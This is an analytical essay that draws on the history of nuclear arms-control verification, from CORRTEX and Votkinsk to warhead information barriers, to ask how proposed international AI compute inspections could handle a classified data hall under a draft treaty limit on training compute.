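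After the second test, on 14 September, the White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had demonstrated the "nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX. This was a generous description, because a cable so close to a bomb can pick up electrical signals from the explosion as well as the shock wave, and those signals could help a rival work out how the bomb was designed. Foreign specialists also had to see the bomb's canister and learn a good deal about the hole around it, whereas seismic monitoring from hundreds of kilometres away requires no such access.

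### How each side examined the other's equipment

The testing protocol that the two countries completed in 1990 deals with this problem in detail. The verifying side had to submit its equipment and circuit diagrams for an initial examination, and the host could reject any component that threatened its security. For each test, the verifying side then delivered two identical sets of recording equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one set for the verifiers to use and could keep the other for up to 30 days and take it apart without foreigners present.

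If the verifying side hid a listening device in one of the two sets, the host would have an even chance of picking that set to examine. Hiding a device in both sets would guarantee that the host examined a set containing one, although its engineers would still have to recognise it. For the sensing cables, the host also shuffled the contents of both sets into two new ones before choosing.

The host also supplied an "anti-intrusiveness device" for each cable, of a type both sides had approved. It cut off any signal unrelated to measuring the shock wave. Verifiers installed it while the host watched, and the host took sole control of it when everyone left the area before the explosion. Afterwards, the verifiers made two identical copies of the recorded data in the host's presence. The host picked one copy, and the other was the only data the verifiers took with them.

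The protocol protected the verifiers too. They operated their own instruments, both sides sealed the recording station when it was empty, and the host's staff could approach the verifiers' cables only under observation. The verifiers could work alone in the station for much of the time before a test. But after the signal-blocking devices were installed and until the final rehearsal, neither side could touch them unless the other was watching.

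For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the protocol allowed CORRTEX measurements and also seismic measurements, which Reagan's officials had dismissed, from three stations inside the host country. Above 35 kilotons, inspectors could examine the hole and take rock samples. The joint experiment had shown that such visits could work, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. But the right to monitor applied only to tests at least 200 days later, and the Soviet Union had conducted its last test that October, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol.

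Van der Vink and Paine argue that the focus on CORRTEX was partly meant to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole prepared in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for policing such a ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues regarded this limitation as a virtue. Work on a method that was useful only for legal tests took time away from negotiating a ban.

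### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

In July 1988, under the INF treaty, up to 30 American inspectors began living outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, under the same treaty. The inspections could continue for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the fence, but could not enter the plant.

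The United States wanted inspectors at Votkinsk because the plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar containers on similar railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to find a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed container. Eight times a year, they could also pick a container at random and have its end opened to look at the missile inside, so anyone trying to smuggle out an SS-20 could not know which container they would choose.

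The Hercules Corporation was still making rocket motors at its Magna plant, and between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The United States put a double fence about two miles long around the site. Soviet inspectors could examine only cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, about the size of the first stage of the banned Pershing II, so the company could keep most of its business private. American escorts accompanied the inspectors, as their commander put it, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

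Events at Votkinsk affected how the Americans treated Soviet inspectors at Magna, and vice versa. The Soviet inspectors lived in a new apartment complex with a swimming pool. The American inspectors lived in a compound of about two and a half acres. They could leave only under escort and had to ask 24 hours ahead, and the Soviets often refused. The location was sensitive, but the restrictions on shopping trips and concerts did not prevent inspectors from measuring railcars.

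### The dispute over the X-ray machine

To measure the second stage, the Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan, large enough for a railcar to pass through. The treaty allowed it, and Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed imaging devices. Even so, they had to approve the documents, construct the building and agree to the operating procedures, and the machine was not ready until January 1990. The procedures allowed CargoScan to measure only the stage's length and diameter.

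In late February Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The tape was probably the most serious issue. An inspector who reads two measurements off a screen learns little about an SS-25, then one of the newest Soviet missiles, but analysts could study everything else in a stored image.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted that the scanner was ready. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed what to do. On 9 March plant officials took it away unscanned. The Americans protested, photographed the railcar and exercised their right to have the missile's container opened. Two more missiles left that day after being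 inspected manually but not scanned.

Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called this probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and reported that the administration feared conservatives would use the episode against new arms agreements. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

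The two sides settled quickly, partly because the disagreement was about how to use the machine, which engineers could resolve on the spot. The Americans had also been able to check the first missile by opening its container, so they did not have to choose between taking the Soviet Union's word and declaring a violation. The Soviet Union had chosen not to install an X-ray machine at Magna, so it had none to lose, but it could have lost its other rights there.

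Under the next treaty, START, which limited long-range missiles, American monitors stayed at Votkinsk but could no longer use X-ray imaging, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Instead, they measured the containers and looked inside them, and the Russians marked each missile with a unique number.

### Plutonium that inspectors were not allowed to measure

Inspectors can check a missile's shape with a tape measure, but a warhead's secrets lie partly in the amount and composition of its nuclear material, which nuclear inspectors would normally want to know. In 1989 American scientists put a detector against a missile launch tube on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and found uranium-235 and plutonium-239 inside. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues concluded in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990) that such a test does not reveal detailed information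 about the warhead's design. Governments were more cautious, because a long, close measurement can reveal much more than a brief one through a launch tube.

By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia had tonnes of plutonium they no longer needed for weapons. In September 1996 they and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to let international inspectors confirm that this material would never return to warheads. Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, was one of the three officials who announced it. He had led the Soviet technical team in the 1988 experiment in Nevada, and later said its main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

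Ordinary safeguards would not have worked because the inspectors would have learned weapons secrets. Many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids nuclear powers to help such countries make them. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the work, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the problem disappears once a country has processed the plutonium until it has no secret properties. But that takes years, and until then nobody outside the country would know whether the material was still there.

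### What happens inside an information barrier

The solution was an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed result. The three parties chose these attributes:

| What inspectors want to know | How the equipment finds out | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is there plutonium in the container? | Gamma rays with energies particular to plutonium | Plutonium detected |
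| Is it the kind used in weapons? | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 |
| Is there enough of it? | Neutrons, combined with the ratio above | Above an agreed mass |

They had not settled the mass, which would probably have differed from one stock to another, so this example uses 2 kilograms. The host puts a sealed container, which may hold a warhead core, into a shielded chamber. Everyone steps back and the doors close. If someone opens a door during the measurement, the equipment shuts down and clears its memory.

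A gamma-ray detector then records the radiation from the container. The pattern shows that plutonium is present and gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, say 0.06. A second instrument counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split on their own and release several neutrons almost at once, so counting these bursts gives the amount of plutonium-240, say 150 grams. A computer inside the barrier divides 150 by 0.06 to get 2,500 grams of plutonium-239, which brings the total to about 2,650 grams of plutonium.

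The computer compares the results with the thresholds, and three green lights come on outside. The inspectors never see the measured values, 0.06 and 2,650. The equipment erases the measurements, and the inspectors seal the container so they can recognise it later.

The thresholds have to stay fixed, because yes-or-no answers protect a secret only if the host controls how many different questions it answers. If inspectors could change the mass limit and repeat the measurement, they could test whether the mass was more than 4 kilograms, then more than 3, and so on. If they already knew it was between 2 and 6 kilograms, five answers would narrow it to a 125-gram range.

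Under the Trilateral Initiative, once sealed containers had passed this test, inspectors would monitor them and check them again when they reached a conversion plant, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification*, a report from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. The plant would turn the plutonium into an unclassified form inside a "black box", out of the inspectors' sight, and the inspectors would use ordinary methods to measure what came out.

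The test can't show that an object is a warhead, because a host could put 3 kilograms of spare weapons plutonium in a can and pass. That hardly mattered here, since the aim was to keep plutonium out of weapons whatever its shape, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that limited the number of warheads. In August 2000 American scientists showed Russian visitors at Los Alamos a more demanding system, which also tested the plutonium's age, its symmetry and whether it was metal.

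### Who can trust the box?

The host has to be sure that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that a green light comes from the object in the chamber and not from a hidden switch. Satisfying both is difficult because whatever one side does to reassure itself gives it a chance to tamper. If Russia builds the machine, it might set it to show green for everything. If the IAEA builds it, a chip might secretly store the full measurements until someone takes the machine home.

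The inspectors can test the machine with unclassified samples, including some that should fail. This would expose a light that was always green, but not one that turned green only when an operator sent a secret radio signal. The inspectors can also choose at random between identical machines and take the spare apart, much as hosts did with the test-site equipment. But they can't examine the machine they have used, even if it gives a suspicious result, because the host will not let them take away electronics that have recorded its secrets.

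Designers tried to reduce the problem by using simple parts, publishing the circuit diagrams and leaving out any memory that keeps data when the power is off. These measures make cheating harder, but Shea still listed the authentication of instruments among the initiative's unsolved problems. In 2009, seven years after the initiative ended, Russian engineers demonstrated a prototype they had built that used the same kinds of measurement.

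### Britain, Norway and a pretend warhead

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying together whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another was dismantling its own. If only nuclear powers could take part, all other countries would have to trust their claims. But showing a Norwegian inspector how a warhead works would violate the NPT.

In their first major exercise, held in Norway in June 2009, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played hosts from a fictional nuclear-armed state, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium so that nobody could reveal a real secret. The inspectors followed the mock weapon through dismantlement using seals, photographs, radiation checks and a jointly designed information barrier, which showed a green light if it detected the cobalt. In December 2010,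 Norwegians acted as inspectors in Britain, with the British as hosts.

The two governments told the other NPT members that managed access could let foreign inspectors follow a warhead's dismantlement without learning how to build a weapon. Seals and records gave the inspectors reasonable confidence that the object leaving one room was the one that entered the next. They had much more trouble confirming that it was a real warhead to begin with, because everything they knew about it came from the host. Without that confirmation, even perfect records would not show that a warhead had been dismantled.

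The hosts' safety rules also limited what the inspectors could do. Visitors can't bring whatever electronics they want into a building that contains explosives, so the host needs to approve the equipment and may want to supply it. The partners therefore designed the barrier together from the beginning, so that each side understood every part. This helped, but knowing the design wasn't enough for the inspectors to confirm that the machine in front of them still matched it.

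The exercises are better evidence about procedures than about how rivals would behave. Britain and Norway are NATO allies, and the "secret" object in the 2009 exercise was a piece of cobalt. In a real inspection, the host would have more reason to hide things and the inspectors more reason to suspect it of doing so.

### Why no treaty has used one

The Trilateral Initiative failed because the US and Russian governments had lost interest by 2002, not because the equipment was unworkable. Its participants held 98 joint events over six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), and negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001. Rockwood, a specialist in safeguards law, thinks the model could still be useful. But the arms treaty that the two countries signed in May 2002 had no inspections of its own, and neither country concluded an agreement with the IAEA based on the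 model.

The larger treaties did not need an information barrier because they mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are easier to count. Under New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. They used neutron detectors only to confirm a host's declaration that an object was not nuclear. No one had to hide the readings, because a reading close to zero reveals nothing about how a warhead works.

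Panda and James McKeon argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. The history of these projects mostly supports that view, but the unsolved authentication problem also gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to wait. That problem would become harder with more parties. Two governments can each take apart a spare machine, but if fifty must trust the same machine's result, most will have to rely on someone else's engineers. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that countries inspected each other directly in 95% of the two-party cases in their data, while nearly half of the cases under wider treaties used inspectors from an international body.

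## How proposed compute inspections would handle classified work

Researchers who design AI inspections expect some data centres to hold secrets, and they have put much of their effort into checks that reveal little. They have paid less attention to what should happen when a government closes a room to inspectors, a gap that matters more if the room holds many chips.

### Four thousand chips behind a locked door

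Suppose an American company owns a data centre with 40,000 AI chips in an allied country, and 4,000 of those chips are in a closed hall where they do classified work for an American intelligence agency. Both countries have joined a treaty that bans using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. That limit comes from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. It is an early version of the draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The limit is strict enough to rule out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations according to the later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

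Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of that. The hall then performs 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, twelve times the limit. It would reach the limit in just over a week.

At this rate, a single chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year. If the hall must stay below 10²⁴ operations a year, only about 79 chips could be exempt from inspection, or about 40 if they use a less precise number format that doubles their speed. Exempting a small secret installation might therefore do little harm, but exempting this hall would leave enough uninspected compute for about fifty forbidden training runs a year.

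The agency may be complying with the treaty. The limit applies to a single training run, and a hall that spends 90 days searching satellite images with an existing model has trained nothing. But to rule out a violation by accounting alone, inspectors would have to confirm about 92% of the hall's work over 90 days, or 98% over a year. For the whole site, they would have to confirm 99.8% over a year. Power meters alone are unlikely to be that accurate. Baker and colleagues warn that small-scale uses could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error, and they designed their scheme for very large projects. The hall is large enough to qualify, but a run that this treaty forbids could be much smaller.

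### What the draft treaty would require

MIRI's early draft would require states to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, with no exemption for classified sites. Inspectors may treat clusters differently according to "their sensitivity as relevant to national security", but the draft does not specify what they would leave out at a sensitive one. If no method gives inspectors enough assurance, the chips "must be powered off", so an agency doing classified work would have to accept some kind of check or stop using them.

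The commentary on the later version acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. It says someone must still check these sites, but leaves the method to talks between those agencies and the governments that run the treaty. It also concedes that states might resent a system that treats some sites more leniently than others.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. Under the If Anyone Builds It version, a majority of a 15-member Executive Council can approve one, and access "must be granted by the nation in which the site is present" within 24 hours. Until then, officials may search vehicles and people leaving the site, although chemical weapons inspectors may not search people. In 24 hours, the hall could perform about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is more than the draft's separate limit for further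 training of an existing model, and staff could delete files in minutes.

The confidentiality clause requires inspectors to take "absolute care to protect the sensitive information of the inspected state". They may give the Executive Council only information "pertinent to the treaty". But the draft doesn't specify who decides what is pertinent, gives the inspected state no right to review a report before it leaves the country, and sets no penalty for an inspector who leaks. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit must approve the inspectors, which gives the inspected state some protection. It could also use that power to delay the visit by repeatedly rejecting proposed inspectors.

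The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, changes who can see the results. It makes the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council and supports each country's own efforts to check compliance. To support those efforts, the treaty's technical body must give both governments everything it collects, including inspection results, unfiltered. Inspectors' precautions at an American facility would therefore do little to keep their findings from China, probably the government the agency worries about most. The paper does list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

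### Moving the secrets away from the chips

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. Inspectors could then reach the servers without seeing that equipment. Scher and Thiergart would instead gather AI chips into a small number of monitored facilities, whoever owns or uses them. The MIRI draft includes a similar request that states not mix AI chips with unrelated computers in declared buildings.

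Housing AI chips apart from other secret work is probably the cheapest protection, and governments could adopt it before they agree on any treaty. However, it protects only secrets located near the chips. If the computation itself is classified, the secret would move with the chips to any new building. Gathering classified work in a few known places would also make it easier for an enemy to target.

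Harack and colleagues at Oxford expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret purposes, and they designed their scheme so that a treaty could cover even those uses. One possible approach they list for research is to build data centres inside shipping containers, which both sides would inspect and an army could then move to an undisclosed location. The monitoring equipment inside would have to keep reporting without revealing where it was.

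### Confirming a claim without seeing the work

Suppose the agency declares that the hall spent the past 90 days running existing models and trained nothing large. A combination of network taps, re-runs and a jointly trusted facility could test that claim in six steps:

1. Every cable between the hall and the outside world passes through a gateway, and cameras and guards make sure that there is no other way out.
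2. The gateway computes a hash of the data passing through it. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can compute the hash again, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.
3. The inspectors receive the hashes and record when they arrive. The agency keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the agency sends the matching data, code and models to the trusted facility.
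5. Computers there recompute the hashes, which shows whether the agency has substituted other data. They then repeat the declared work to see whether it produces the recorded output.
6. The inspectors learn whether the records matched and whether the work was within the rules.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the gateway in detail. The agency could smuggle out results by varying the timing of the data or by writing messages in the data's technical labels, so the gateway evens out the timing and replaces the changeable parts of the labels with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The agency might fear that the gateway sends the inspectors more than hashes, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the agency a copy of everything they receive. Neither side has to trust a processor that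 the other controls, which was the problem that the designers of information barriers for warheads never fully solved.

According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand, regardless of the total number of records. But a training run can use enormous amounts of computing while sending almost nothing outside. The gateway is designed to catch the results of secret work as they leave, and it doesn't directly prevent the work. Analysts inside the hall could use a forbidden model without sending its answers through the gateway. To catch that, inspectors would also want taps on the cables between the chips, which carry the data used in training.

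For a training job, the operator saves copies of the model as it learns, and the trusted facility re-runs the work between a few of these copies. Repeating 2% of the hall's work over the same 90 days would take about 80 chips. The results may not match exactly, because AI chips can round the same calculation slightly differently each time. A cheat could exploit whatever difference the inspectors agree to tolerate. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is also an unsolved problem.

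An intelligence agency would like the trusted facility least. Harack and colleagues describe it as a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together, and where neither can see the data. An inspecting state could run tests there without revealing them to the state it was testing. But the agency would have to send its models, and perhaps its raw intelligence, to a building that a rival had helped to construct and that would be an obvious target for spies. Putting the centre on an American base would reassure a US agency but worry the other parties. The agency would also have to store everything it might have to produce later, including material it would normally destroy.

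### What engineers have tested

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A visit would confirm that a hall held 4,000 chips, for example, but would reveal much less about what the chips were computing. The survey also cites an earlier assessment by Brundage and colleagues, who found the most demanding audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Those audits would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample chips.

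Some current AI chips offer confidential computing, which protects data during processing and lets an outsider verify which program is running. Harack and colleagues think this could allow inspections to start quickly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the most capable governments, which would hold the chips in their own buildings and could take them apart. The agency in the example has both the chips and the expertise to do this.

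The gateway is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. They based their calculations on commercial services that answer customers' queries, so a data hall used for intelligence work, with different traffic, would need a separate study.

Work on sensors is slightly further along. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) proposes checking a declared job by its electrical pattern, without reading any data, and is based on measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. Checking one chip on a test bench is much easier than checking 4,000 chips whose operator may be trying to disguise their work. Detailed electrical measurements can also reveal secrets, and attackers have used them for decades to recover encryption keys. An agency might therefore object more strongly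 to such a sensor than to a human inspector.

Because individual verification methods are unreliable, Baker and colleagues propose using six at once: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's intelligence agencies. A state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. They expect that states could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress, and that the other three need little new technology.

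Whistleblowers and interviews are probably least useful in a classified hall, because an intelligence agency limits how many people know what happens there and selects them for loyalty. An employee who talked might also go to prison. To address this, the MIRI draft would forbid states to prosecute people who report violations in good faith, and would cancel any contract that requires their silence. This would be a remarkable promise for an intelligence agency's government to make, because the employee would decide whether a secret was evidence of a violation.

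### China's complaint about Nvidia

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to prove that a chip contains nothing hidden. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to be sold in China within American export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to report their location, and asked Nvidia to explain the risk and supply documents. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or remote off switches.

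China did not publish technical evidence for its suspicion, and it had a commercial reason to steer its companies towards Chinese chips. Still, Nvidia could not easily have proved its innocence, because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip after manufacture, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. A host country would have the same suspicion about a location tracker added for a treaty, as would the United States about a Chinese-made monitoring chip in a data hall used by American intelligence agencies.

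For this reason, the Oxford researchers are more optimistic about separate devices placed outside the AI chips. These can be slower and simpler, and the two sides could make them together in an older type of factory. The researchers think engineers might design, build and install them in several months of concentrated work, whereas new features in the chips themselves would take years to spread.

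Even flawless devices would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about small secret data centres, where a state could develop new training methods undetected. If the treaty exempted the hall closed for classified work, it would create the same weakness at a much larger, publicly known site.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

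Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose a new organisation for AI that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An unusual reading could trigger a visit automatically, without a government requesting it. They argue that governments tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected state has a powerful protector. They also analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015, and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

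The proposal fits the example well, because few American allies would want to accuse the United States of hiding a training run in another ally's territory. The evidence for the proposal is weaker. The analysis came from a two-day research event in April 2026 and was published as a blog post that does not give the data behind the claim about protectors. States without a protector also seem to have escaped challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A count of clauses shows what governments agreed to, which may differ from what worked.

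Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the comparison, including the many civilian uses of AI chips. AI also changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Qualified inspectors would also be hard to recruit, since international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 or more.

False alarms could be an even bigger problem. If a country had 200 monitored sites, inspectors reviewed each one monthly, and 1% of those reviews raised a false alarm, there would be 24 unnecessary visits a year. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections per country each year. An intelligence agency's data hall would probably set off more alarms than most sites, because its workload would jump during a military crisis. Other governments would learn from the alarm that something was happening, and inspectors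 would arrive when the agency least wanted them.

### Who could refuse entry

The MIRI draft requires the host to open the site, but in the example the allied host doesn't control access to the hall. If American guards kept the inspectors out, the host would be breaking the treaty because of a decision made in Washington. The agreement that opened American missile bases in Europe to Soviet inspectors dealt with the opposite case, in which the owner was willing to allow inspections and needed the hosts' consent. Here the host would need the owner's consent before the treaty took effect.

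The United States might not be breaching any explicit duty to grant access. The draft makes each state responsible for activities within its jurisdiction, but an American company's site abroad could fall within the jurisdiction of two states. The draft does not specify which of them would have to declare the hall or open it to inspectors. Under the later version, a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States could also block one, while the host might not have a seat. Blocking an inspection would not end the continuous monitoring required at declared sites.

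Another ally could object if the hall processed its intelligence. Originator control might prevent the United States from showing that material to anyone without the ally's permission, and the ally might not have joined the treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* does not mention intelligence partners.

The more technical proposals don't settle the question. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organisations should carry out the checks, and Scher and Thiergart set aside enforcement and collective decision-making. The executive summary by Harack and colleagues treats the location of the trusted facility as a political choice, but doesn't discuss data centres that are hosted by one state and owned by another.

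Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, or even as a sign that the state is hiding a worse one. That is sensible when one government controls the site, but when three are involved, it could punish the host for protecting another state's secret. A fairer treaty would name one state as responsible for each classified hall and bar the hall from opening until the other governments had agreed in writing to the inspection procedure.

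### Exclusion, managed access or an information barrier

Full exclusion would protect everything about the agency's work except the hall's existence, but it would leave about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a year unchecked. The parties could tolerate excluding only roughly 79 chips, and that cap would have to cover all of a country's closed halls combined, since developers are learning to train one model across several sites. The parties also could not count the closed hall against a national compute allowance, because a limit on the size of a single training run does not set a national total.

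Managed access would work better if the agency only wanted to run existing models. Before any classified data arrived, inspectors could count the chips and watch engineers wire them into groups of 64, with only slow links between groups. One group would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in a year, below the limit. Inspectors could then seal the network equipment and return periodically to check the seals, with screens off and the racks partly covered. They would learn the size of the hall and roughly what kind of work it could do, but nothing about the agency's targets or results.

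Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the links between chips especially promising, and think engineers could add them with minor changes to existing technology. Their example, a group of 128 chips, would be too large for this treaty because it would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months. Better methods of training over slow connections could also make the limit ineffective, so the parties would have to review the permitted group size regularly.

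An information barrier built from the gateway, the re-runs and the trusted facility would give the agency more freedom. The agency could train models below the limit or use all 4,000 chips on one problem, and inspectors would learn little more than whether it had complied. As with the barriers for warheads, the parties would have to agree in advance on the inspectors' questions.

The barrier would also have to be very accurate. Scher and Thiergart think checks should make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. A run that would take the hall a week would then take about two years, and to slow it that much, inspectors would have to account for roughly 99% of the hall's computing. None of the proposals reports a working system that can do this for a secret workload.

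If governments signed a treaty in the next year or two, managed access with restricted wiring therefore looks like the most practical choice for this hall. The agency would have to give up large-scale training and any simulation that needs thousands of chips working closely together. If the agency considered that work essential, the United States would probably demand an exemption or stay out of the treaty.
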